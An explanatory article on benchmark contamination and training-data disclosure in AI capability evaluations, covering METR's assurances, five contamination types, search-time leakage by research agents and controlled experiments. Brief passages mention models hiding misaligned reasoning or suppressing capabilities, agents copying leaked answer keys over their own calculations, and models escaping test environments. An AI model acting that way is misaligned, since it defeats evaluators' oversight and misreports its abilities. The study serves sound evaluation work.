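# Training data information and the interpretation of AI capability tests

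## What do evaluators want to know about a model's training data?

An AI language model learns from data that its developer collects, and its abilities depend on what that data contains. Research groups, companies and government institutes test these models for advanced or dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or with laboratory work on viruses. Most outside testers can question the model but cannot see its training data, so they get a score without knowing how the model achieved it.

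In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large corpus, much of it text from the web. In post-training, the developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and has it attempt tasks, rewarding the successful attempts (reinforcement learning). Test material can enter at either stage. Public descriptions of the data can be very general. For example, OpenAI begins its account of the training data in the GPT-5 system card, the document that accompanied the model's release, by calling the datasets "diverse".

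A capability test is a set of tasks meant to measure what a model can do, and a benchmark is a published, reusable capability test. A dangerous capability test measures a skill that could cause severe harm, as in biology, cyberattack or autonomous operation. OpenAI names two such tests among the outside tests of GPT-5: SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and the "time horizon" measurement of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group that studies how well models work on their own. To measure a time horizon, METR gives a model software tasks for which it has estimated how long people need, fits a curve of the model's success against that time, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 170 tasks and estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence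 interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

METR, an external evaluator (one independent of the developer), lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It carried out twelve of the evaluations in partnership with the developer and the other three, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Companies vary in what else they provide. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators can often send a model prompts and read its outputs but not look inside it, get little technical information, and have days rather than weeks to work. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026,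 METR (2026) received two versions of the model, its raw reasoning text, a guide to setting up the test software and updated answers to a questionnaire, and it does not list any training data among these materials.

Developers sometimes offer statements about training in place of the data. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" with raising its confidence in the GPT-5 results. According to the later summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. They guard mainly against a score that is too low. None of them concerns whether the test tasks or their solutions were in the training data, which could make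 a score too high. This emphasis is defensible for METR, which wanted an upper bound on risk, because an inflated score errs on the cautious side. Evaluators who want to know what the model can actually do need assurances against both kinds of error.

### How training data and test data came apart

The difficulty of checking whether a model's training data overlaps with a test is fairly new. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that before web-scale training, test designers generally specified the training set too, so anyone could check that it was separate from the test set. Now the developer chooses the training data and often keeps it secret, while somebody else writes the test and often publishes it. When the data is secret, the test's writer can't measure the overlap. The developer could do so by searching the data for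 a published test's questions, but of the thirty developers Zhang and colleagues examined, only nine had published either their data or adequate overlap figures.

Test material can get into a model's training data in three ways. A test on a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, can end up in a web crawl. A test may also be built from public text. SQuAD, a reading test with a hidden portion, takes its passages from Wikipedia, so the passages are available for training even where the questions are not. Finally, evaluators can leak their own tests when they test a model through a developer's online interface, because they must send it the questions, which the developer may store and use to train a later model.

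### What the information is for

The first use of training data information is to judge contamination, which occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers other than through the skill the test claims to measure. Evaluators lack the count of train-test overlap they need for this: how many of the test's items appear in the training data, and in what form. A bare statement that the developer removed test material before training (decontamination) is not enough, because a search for exact copies and a search for reworded ones can return very different counts.

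Even when no test item is in the training data, a high score can come from recall or from practice on a narrow kind of task, and evaluators want to distinguish these from general skill. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from 2023, when OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said there was no contamination. An outside user then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of the recent ones he tried. The sample is very small, but general programming skill alone would be hard-pressed to explain the difference. To interpret such a score, an evaluator would need to know the share of each topic in the corpus and what tasks were used in post-training. A good result in virology is stronger evidence of general skill if the model has read widely in biology than if it has practised thousands of virology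 exercises in the format of the test. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators can use topic shares to identify dangerous skills a model may have picked up and decide what to test next.

Evaluators also need the information to check claims that a developer has filtered hazardous material out of the corpus so that the model never learns it. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, an evaluator could ask for at least a list of excluded topics. An estimate of how much dual-use material (material with both beneficial and harmful applications) got past the filter, broken down by language and medium, would be more useful. Without that estimate, a low score on a hazard test is ambiguous, because the model may lack the knowledge or the evaluator's prompts may have failed to draw it out. The breakdown matters because an error rate for English text would not show what got through in other languages or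 in images.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed breakdown of the training data would reveal methods that competitors could copy and attackers could exploit, which is the main reason developers disclose less.

### Five ways an answer can reach a model

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) counts a test as contaminated if its tasks, answers or close variants appeared in training, or if the model could find them during the test, for instance by browsing. This is wider than everyday use, in which "contamination" often means only that the test was in the training data. The playbook recommends private or newly constructed tasks where possible. This advice is sound, but in *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination into five kinds by the countermeasure each defeats, and conclude that keeping a test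 private prevents only one of them.

Evaluators sort information by whether the model got it through training or during the test and, if through training, by what it is about. Information from training can be about the test item itself, the evidence someone used to write the item, the later event that settled the answer, or only the family of problems the item belongs to.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can infer the cause of a laboratory result from measurements. The evaluator describes a virus that infects bacteria. It grows poorly in a new strain of its host at first, but thrives after ten rounds of growth. The evaluator then gives the model a table of growth measurements and asks which of four genes has changed. The right answer is the gene for the protein the virus uses to attach to its host.

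In **direct contamination**, the evaluator posts the question and answer online, a crawler collects the page, and the model trains on it. The contamination is still direct if the corpus contains only a paraphrase or translation, although a search for matching words would then miss it. Angulo and colleagues count contamination as direct if withholding the test would have prevented the exposure, as it would have here.

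In **derivative contamination**, the evaluator keeps the question private but has taken the experiment from a journal article that names the gene, and that article is in the corpus. The model can answer by recalling the article and ignore the table. Angulo and colleagues regard this problem as endemic in expert fields, because evaluators there can only use answers that somebody has already documented. Evaluators can remedy it by tracking where each item comes from and writing items whose answer no single source contains.

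Whether the recalled article counts as contamination depends on which capability the score is claimed to show. On this account, prior exposure is contamination only when it lets the model reach the score without using that capability. Recalling the article would therefore invalidate a test of whether the model can infer a cause from data, but not a test of whether it can tell a user which gene is responsible, where recall is the capability claimed.

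**Temporal contamination.** Suppose an evaluator asks a model to predict which viral gene explains a set of published measurements, when nobody yet knows the answer. A year later, a laboratory sequences the virus and publishes the result, and the next model trains on data from after that date. Checking the question's sources would not reveal the problem, because they all predate the discovery. The evaluator has to limit the test to questions still unresolved at the model's training cutoff, the date at which its data ends, and has to trust the cutoff that the developer reports.

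**Distributional contamination** occurs when a test item is new but follows a template that is common in the training data. It can occur even if the evaluator invents both the virus and the measurements after the cutoff, so that no document contains the answer. If the training data is full of exercises in which a virus adapts to a new host and the attachment gene turns out to be responsible, the model can pick that gene without reading the table. Angulo and colleagues point to mathematical word problems, where models with high scores often fail once someone changes the names or numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Their procedure is to fix a set of such changes before scoring and report results on the original and the altered items. In the example, the evaluator would alter the measurements so that they point to another gene and see whether the model's answer changes. A gap between the original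 and altered scores that is larger than chance would explain is evidence of distributional contamination, but not proof.

Acquired contamination occurs when the model finds the answer while taking the test. It may come across the question and its answer key while browsing the web, or open an answer file that the evaluator left in the test environment by mistake.

In the derivative, temporal and distributional cases, the question stayed private, but the model still had the answer or a shortcut to it. Privacy gives partial protection against acquired contamination, because a model cannot look up a question that exists nowhere online. The model may still find the article behind the question by searching, or read a private answer key left in a folder it can access.

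The scheme also shows when an evaluator depends on the developer. To establish direct, derivative or temporal contamination, an evaluator often needs access to the corpus or a verified cutoff. Angulo and colleagues hold that evaluators can establish the other two types, distributional and acquired, alone, because altering test items and reading the record of a test run require no training data. This is mostly right for acquired contamination but only partly right for distributional contamination. Altered items can show that a model relies on a pattern, but a badly designed test could produce the same result. Angulo and colleagues distinguish distributional contamination from bad test design by whether the training distribution is the cause, which is hard to show without seeing the data.

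The five categories are recent, and their proponents have not yet tried them on a broad set of documented cases. The proponents audited published evaluations and found none that addressed all five, but two outside coders in the audit often disagreed about whether the "acquired" category applied.

### Answers found during the test

Complete knowledge of the training data would not rule out acquired contamination, in which a model obtains answers during the test. Even if an evaluator searched the whole training corpus and found no trace of the test, a model with a search tool could still look up the answer partway through. Because this depends on the particular run, model and set of tools, a benchmark's creators cannot certify in advance that later users will be free of the problem. It can also occur without web access. Coding tests often give the model a copy of a software project, and the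 project's version history sometimes contains the fix that the task asks for. In rare cases a model may also break out of the test environment, and cutting its network connection cannot be relied on to prevent this.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often search leads a model to the test itself. They ran three research agents from the company Perplexity, which search the web before answering, on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions, which each agent went through four times. They logged every source an agent retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if the web address of any source contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

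| Share of usable answers with a Hugging Face copy among the sources | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The abstract's figure of about 3% is accurate for HLE but too high for SimpleQA. On HLE, the agents scored higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, by more than 10 percentage points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. In some logs, an agent noted that the dataset's answer differed from its own calculation and gave the dataset's answer. The agents had no such advantage on contaminated GPQA questions.

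Contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues repeated them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak raised an overall HLE score by roughly half a point, less than the 2.2-point gap between two OpenAI models they cite to show how close the rankings are. However, their detector covered only one website. When they restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA dropped, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Later pages therefore helped, though not necessarily by giving away answers, and Perplexity's date filter is incomplete. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link at the time, possibly because their tools could not read its dataset previews.

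HLE and GPQA are both gated on Hugging Face, but other users have uploaded open copies. Some of these users first removed the canary string, a unique marker that test designers include so that developers can recognise the file and exclude it from training data.

A web address alone is weak evidence that an agent benefited. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined what the pages contained. It tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three cases: the agent found a suspicious address, the question or its source, or the question with its answer. Accuracy on questions where suspicious addresses turned up was higher on four benchmarks and lower on two, so the addresses alone predicted little. Finding the answer mattered a great deal. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical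 licensing exams, the agent's current answer was right in 8% of cases at the step where it found the answer and in 90% one step later, though steps with no answer yet were counted as wrong. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied benchmark from Indian entrance exams, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

Wang and colleagues estimate the resulting inflation at up to 4% on a subset of 149 HLE questions. This figure matches the gap between the agent's score on the whole subset (24.8%) and its score on the questions where no suspicious address appeared (20.8%), but that gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two groups. The paper's detector found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could raise the score by about two points at most.

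Exposure to a test's answers can also occur with little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% even without web search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had a leakage rate of 0% on MedQA and 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles. Restricting an agent's search protects a test only if the agent can't search the sources used to build that test.

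Angulo and colleagues consider acquired contamination the easiest kind to check, because the evidence is in transcripts that the evaluator already has. This is true for evaluators who run the model in their own software and keep every query and page. From the commercial agents, Wang and colleagues got only the final answer, a summary and a list of visited web addresses. They had to match the pages to the questions and confirm each leaked answer by hand.

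## How much can contamination raise a test score?

A search of the training data can show that a model saw a test item, but not that seeing it changed the score. The model might have answered correctly anyway, or it might have retained nothing useful. A short formula connects the two questions. If a model saw a share f of a test's items, its score is

S = (1 − f)·a + f·b

where a is its accuracy on the items it did not see and b its accuracy on the items it did. If both groups of items are equally hard, a is also the score the model would have reached without any exposure. Contamination then raised the score by S − a, which equals f·(b − a).

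Suppose a model scores 62% on a test, and 30% of the items appear in its training data. If exposure had no effect, the model would also have scored 62% without it. If exposure instead led the model to get every exposed item right, those items supply 30 of the 62 points, and the other 32 come from the remaining 70% of the test. Accuracy on that part is 32/70, or about 46%. The score without exposure therefore lies between about 46% and 62%, provided that exposure never hurts and the exposed items are as hard as the rest. Subtracting all 30 points to get 32% would be too large a correction, because it assumes that the model would have failed every exposed item without exposure, even though it passes about 46% of the items it never saw.

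The lower limit on a drops quickly as the overlap grows, from 58% at an overlap of 10% to 24% at 50%. It reaches zero at 62%, where the model could have correctly answered all the items it had seen and none of the others. Evaluators who don't know f must allow for any value of a from 0% to 62%. Knowing that the overlap is 30% narrows that range to 16 points, and separate accuracies for the exposed and unexposed items would give a single value. If the developer reported 80% on the exposed items at that overlap, a would be about 54% and the inflation about 8 points.

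That last step relies heavily on the questions being equally difficult, which is often doubtful. Questions that appear widely online may be easier than the rest, or may concern subjects the model has read more about. Nobody can fully separate the effect of these differences from the effect of exposure in a finished model. Researchers can avoid the problem by planting test questions in the training data, but this is usually too expensive with large models.

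### Estimates from existing models

Early reports by developers often found substantial overlap but little effect on scores. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for instance, concluded that contamination had hardly changed the results. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, argued that such findings were probably due to poor measures of overlap. If a measure flags many items that didn't help the model, or misses many that did, the flagged and unflagged groups will have similar scores even when contamination has raised the model's overall score.

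The ConTAM method judges an overlap measure by whether models do better on the items it flags. The "estimated performance gain" is the score on the whole test minus the score on the unflagged items (S − a in the formula). ConTAM plots this gain against the share of the test flagged as the flagging threshold is relaxed. A rising curve means the model does well on the newly flagged items, while a falling curve suggests that they are false alarms.

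Singh and colleagues compared four measures of contamination on 13 benchmarks and seven models from 2023, four from Meta's Llama 1 family and three from the open Pythia family. All four measures are based on runs of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a test item shares with the training data. Three of them add up all the matching runs in an item. The fourth, "longest match", counts only the longest run, as a share of the item's length, so that stock phrases from unrelated documents do not add up to a high score. Using longest match, the study found a statistically significant gain from contamination in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark pairs, compared with 33 to 37 using each of the other measures.

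Short runs of matching tokens predicted gains best. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, one of the measures flagged 68% of items with runs of eight tokens and 34% with runs of ten, and the model did better on the items that were no longer flagged. Ignoring runs that occurred only a few times in the corpus also excluded items with a measurable gain.

With the best contamination measure for each benchmark, the largest Llama model gained an estimated 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 on the programming test HumanEval. It gained an estimated 10 points or more on three other benchmarks. The Pythia models gained about 2 to 8 points on the benchmarks where they gained at all. On three mathematics and programming tests, a lenient threshold flagged up to about 90% of the items as contaminated for Pythia, without any gain in accuracy.

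One test item suggests how a stronger model might use a partial match in its training data that a weaker one cannot. The item is a school mathematics question about how many wheels are left after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest match in the training data was a phrase about 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. This is weak evidence, since larger models are also better at arithmetic, but the larger models gained more from contamination on about half the benchmarks. The smaller models gained more on tests such as TriviaQA, where the larger ones already scored well and had less room to improve.

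These estimates may be too high because Singh and colleagues chose the measure and threshold for each benchmark by looking for the clearest gain, which favours large values. They also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a badly chosen measure could simply pick out easy items. The study is good evidence that a report of "no effect" can result from the way a developer counts overlap, but weaker evidence that removing the flagged items from training would have lowered the largest Llama model's score by 25 points.

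### Copies, model size and forgetting

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured the effect directly by training small models from scratch on data planted with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They split the questions at random into groups, inserted each group a different number of times, and held out 10,000 questions. They also removed near-duplicates so that a planted question would not give away the answer to a held-out one. The table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 model. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

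| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

The columns correspond to a and b in the formula, and they show why f alone is a poor guide. Seeing 30% of a test four times would raise the largest model's score by about 5 points, while seeing the same items 144 times would raise it by 13. An overlap report that counts each item once, however often it occurs, would give the same figure in both cases.

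Contamination raises scores more in larger models and less in models trained on more data. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, including four copies of each contaminated test question raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5 points and the largest's by 20. Twelve copies raised the accuracy of a 124-million-parameter model by 18 points when it was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but had no measurable effect at fifteen times the Chinchilla amount.

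They attribute this to forgetting. In a separate run, they planted the questions during one early stretch of training and then continued with fresh text. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, even the questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. When they instead continued by training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the effect remained. Within a run, questions had the most effect when spread evenly through training, less when they came late, and the least when they came early.

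Bordt and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, by adding four copies each of four benchmarks to its training data partway through training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks, and there was no significant difference on the other two.

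Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate (which scales the size of each update) and λ the decay setting, then after T further steps the direct contribution of an earlier update has shrunk by the factor

w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ)…(1 − γ_Tλ)

In the experiments, the models forgot faster than this product shrank. Anyone who knows a developer's training settings can therefore use the product as a rough guide to how long the effect of an early exposure lasts. By this calculation, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's much larger Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is a heuristic, because early data also influences the course of later training, and Bordt and colleagues tested no models above 7 billion parameters. They also tested only exact copies of test questions,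 and only in pretraining.

### When the model has to write out the answer

In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rate the right option above a few others, so a faint memory may be enough. Many current tests require a worked solution or a program, so the model has to reproduce or derive a long text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied this second kind of test using MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, with a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

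With ten or fewer copies of the MATH test set in the training data, scores stayed close to those of the clean models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to nearly the maximum. By contrast, in the multiple-choice experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a model of almost the same size, at the same ratio of data to parameters, gained 11 points from only four copies. One hundred copies of the MATH test set come to about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's training data, which is an unrealistic amount of leakage.

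A single copy did leave a trace in the models' predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the text of the reference solutions, and fitted it to the curve

L = E + C₀·C^(−α)

where C is the computing power spent on training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the floor the loss approaches as C grows without limit. For clean data the floor was 3.59. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy were already below it, so by this measure one copy was worth more than unlimited training on clean text. The floor is an extrapolation from five small models and should not be taken literally. Still, the result separates exposure from its consequence quite sharply, since the same single copy had almost no effect on the score.

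The difference comes from the length of the answer. If a model reciting a memorized solution gets each token right 99% of the time, it completes 100 tokens without an error in 37% of attempts and 400 tokens in 2%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the error rate per token usually falls as the solution goes on, because the preceding text makes the rest easier to recall. After light exposure, the error rate falls too little, and the chance of finishing without an error shrinks exponentially with length. After heavier exposure, that chance shrinks more slowly. After very heavy exposure, the error rate falls so fast that the chance levels off above zero, and the model can recite solutions of any length.

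Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model pick less likely tokens more often, can disrupt this recitation. Scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, models that had seen 1,000 copies scored a fortieth of what they did at 0 and did no better than clean models, while lightly contaminated models lost only about half their score. The drop was larger on longer solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Two evaluators who test the same contaminated model at different temperatures could therefore get very different scores.

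Later training also changed the effect of contamination. Training on more fresh text improved clean models' predictions on the test but worsened contaminated models' predictions, which fits the earlier results on forgetting. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and harmed those that had seen more. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the harm to fine-tuning overwriting memorized solutions, and suggest that a fall in accuracy after fine-tuning may sometimes be a sign that contamination is wearing off. However, they measured this effect in the loss and on small models.

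When the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, scores fell back to about zero at every level of contamination. The paper concludes that the models had memorized text and learned no mathematics from it. The experiment can't show much more than that, because the clean models could solve practically none of the problems. A large model that can already solve half of them might use a remembered solution in ways that these models could not.

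### Exposure as a controlled treatment

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026, not the Singh behind ConTAM) used larger models and designed the tasks so that skill could not affect the comparison. Each programming task has a missing value, four candidates for it, and an arbitrary key. A private list pairs each key with the correct value. Nothing in the task reveals the pairing, so a model that has not seen it can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. The test software inserts the model's choice into a database query or a short Python function and runs the result on hidden data. Singh kept a task only if the correct value passed every hidden check and each wrong value failed at least a quarter of them.

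Singh made 2,048 families of such tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python, and randomly divided each half into groups A and B. He then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an existing model. One adapter was trained on the pairings for group A and another on those for group B, with the same background material for both. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't. Singh compares the two scores for the same task, so exposed tasks can't look better just because they are easier.

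The experiment used two models, Mistral 7B (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 31B (31 billion), and nearly 590,000 generated answers. Singh also tested two altered versions of each task, one reworded and one with renamed tables or data fields.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain, new wording | Gain, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
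| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

All twelve gains are larger than chance would explain. Only the private list could raise a model's accuracy above 25%, so the gains are unusually clean evidence that exposure alone can raise a score. They are also small given the amount of exposure. Each adapter was trained on each of its pairings 64 times (32 repeats in each of two formats), yet accuracy on exposed items stayed below 36%. An evaluator who assumed that a model always gets exposed items right would have overestimated the effect several times over.

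The size of the gains depends on choices that have no counterpart in ordinary training. Singh set each adapter's strength between 0.28 and 0.44, where 0 switches it off, and used a high temperature of 1.8 for Gemma on SQL. Other settings might have produced larger or smaller effects. He trained only one adapter for each combination of model, language and group, so the error margins exclude variation between training runs. The tasks are artificial, and the adapters imitate late fine-tuning rather than exposure to stray copies in a web corpus. Singh therefore warns against treating the results as estimates of natural contamination.

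### Why the findings disagree

New wording eliminated the gains in the MATH experiment but not in *LeakScale*, because the models had learned different things. A small model that has memorized a solution word for word needs the original wording to recite it. In *LeakScale*, the model learned to connect a key with a value, and the key stayed the same in every version of the task. The model therefore only had to recall one fact in a new context, which is much easier than recognizing a reworded mathematics problem.

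Model size probably matters as well. Bordt and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained over 20 points from training on reworded test questions, and they suspect that their own models were too small to benefit from related text in this way. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which fine-tuning on leaked test questions opened an average gap of 0.19 between performance on the original questions and on paraphrases, though the gap varied widely. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's legitimate training questions opened no such gap, which suggests that at least part of the benefit from the leaked questions was tied to their exact wording.

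The forgetting experiments are harder to reconcile with ConTAM, where even rare matches in the corpus were associated with higher scores. One possible reason is the ratio of data to parameters. The largest Llama 1 model was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 20 per parameter, and Bordt and colleagues also found strong effects at that ratio. Another possible reason is that items with matching text online are easier for reasons unrelated to exposure. The only way to distinguish between these explanations would be to retrain the Llama models without the matching text, which would be very expensive at that scale.

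Later models usually train on far more data for their size. Llama 3 70B, for example, reportedly used 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. A few copies from early pretraining are therefore more likely to have lost their effect. But larger models retain more from each copy, and nobody has measured the net effect in a controlled experiment at the scale of the most capable systems. Test items that enter during the last stages of training are a greater concern, because little new text follows to weaken their effect. For an evaluator trying to narrow the range between 46% and 62%, the number of copies and when they entered training may therefore matter as much as the overlap percentage.

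## What does contamination do to tests of dangerous capabilities?

If a test is meant to detect dangerous capabilities, an evaluator who knows only that a model's uncontaminated score lies between 46% and 62% may see no need to narrow the range. Contamination normally raises scores, so taking the 62% at face value overestimates the model and leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards. That mistake is less harmful than releasing a dangerous model as safe. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, applies this argument to METR's time horizons. The contributor thinks the biases consistently push the results in the "scarier direction", so readers can treat the results as an upper bound, and adds that the burden of proof should fall on people who call a system safe.

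The argument is sound for low scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The evaluator decides in advance that a model scoring below 60% lacks expert skill. Contamination does not undermine that conclusion as long as exposure to the questions never lowers scores, because a model that scores 55% with leaked questions would have scored at most 55% without them.

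A score of 62% is harder to interpret. In the same example, a result above 60% is only minor evidence of danger and means further tests are needed. If 30% of the questions had leaked, the model's real level could be slightly above the undergraduates' or 14 points below it.

### What an inflated score costs

Unnecessary safeguards can obstruct legitimate research, since a model that refuses hazardous questions about viruses will probably also refuse some questions from vaccine researchers. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want test reports to be detailed enough for outsiders to avoid both too much caution and too little. A developer might still reasonably accept this drawback for a single release decision.

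The argument is weaker when evaluators want to know whether a new model is more capable than the last. Suppose one model would score 40% without exposure to the test and its successor 60%, but both have memorized half of the questions and answers. Their scores become 70% and 80%. The gap halves because the memorized questions no longer distinguish the two models. An evaluator could become complacent, concluding that little has changed when the newer model is much more capable.

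A virology test similarly hid progress between two models, though the cause was the test's format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Memorized answers would hide progress in much the same way as an easy format does.

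### Cyber tests with published solutions

Many cyber tests consist of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or decode a message to find a secret string, the flag. Most of these exercises come from human competitions, and contestants often post their solutions afterwards, sometimes with the flag. Flags are also short, so a model may need much less exposure to memorize one than to memorize a long worked answer. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time will recite a 20-token flag correctly in 82% of attempts.

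An early case involved InterCode, a benchmark with 100 such exercises. A public version, Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, uses 78 of them, all from picoCTF, a competition for students. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Transluce, built Docent, a system that uses AI to search transcripts of test runs for problems. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had "solved" broken tasks from memory. Nobody could have solved those tasks by working through them, so this is unusually direct evidence of recall. Other flaws in the benchmark lowered scores. Some exercises lacked software that OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to use, and adding it raised the model's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. An InterCode score could therefore have been too high or too low overall.

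That finding is now out of date, and harder tests have also become too easy for newer models. Cybench contains 40 exercises from four professional competitions, and the hardest exercise took human teams nearly 25 hours. According to AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026), the best model in 2024 solved 12.5% of them, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly solved all 40 at the first attempt and without hints. If even ten exercises were missing from the training data, contamination through training could not explain a perfect score, because the model solved those ten too. But Cybench has been public since 2024, and its exercises are older still. If the training data covered all 40, the score does not indicate how the model would do on exercises it had not seen.

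Live competitions give better evidence because new challenges have no published solutions yet. Recall is therefore a less likely explanation for a model's success, although a new challenge can closely resemble an old one. Anthropic entered Claude in a Hack The Box contest between AI systems and people, where it kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. In a multi-day competition run by Airbnb, Claude solved nearly half the challenges in under an hour.

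Some evaluators now check after a test whether the model recalled answers from its training data. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Fable 5 in 2026 on 200 security-related coding tasks. The model solved four that no earlier combination of model and agent software had solved, and the company's checks tentatively suggested that it had worked out those solutions rather than recalled them. This evidence covers only four tasks, which tested coding rather than the ability to carry out attacks.

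How much recall matters also depends on what the evaluator claims. A remembered technique may be quite useful to an attacker, since many real systems still contain known flaws, whereas a remembered flag is useless because a real target has no flag. When a model solves an old exercise by recalling the published method, the result is therefore some evidence about the risk to poorly maintained systems, but little evidence about whether the model can find flaws that nobody has described.

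### Biology, where recall can be the hazard

In biology, a model that has only memorized dangerous facts can still pass them on. If the concern is that a novice could obtain a hazardous procedure from the model, the earlier distinction between recalling a journal article and inferring its result from data doesn't matter. An evaluator who discarded every question whose answer appears in the literature would underestimate that risk.

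Recalling the literature is different from recalling an answer key. A model that has learned that the answer to a multiple-choice question is C may be unable to help a user who asks about the same subject in different words. The model's score on that question would be inflated under any interpretation of the test.

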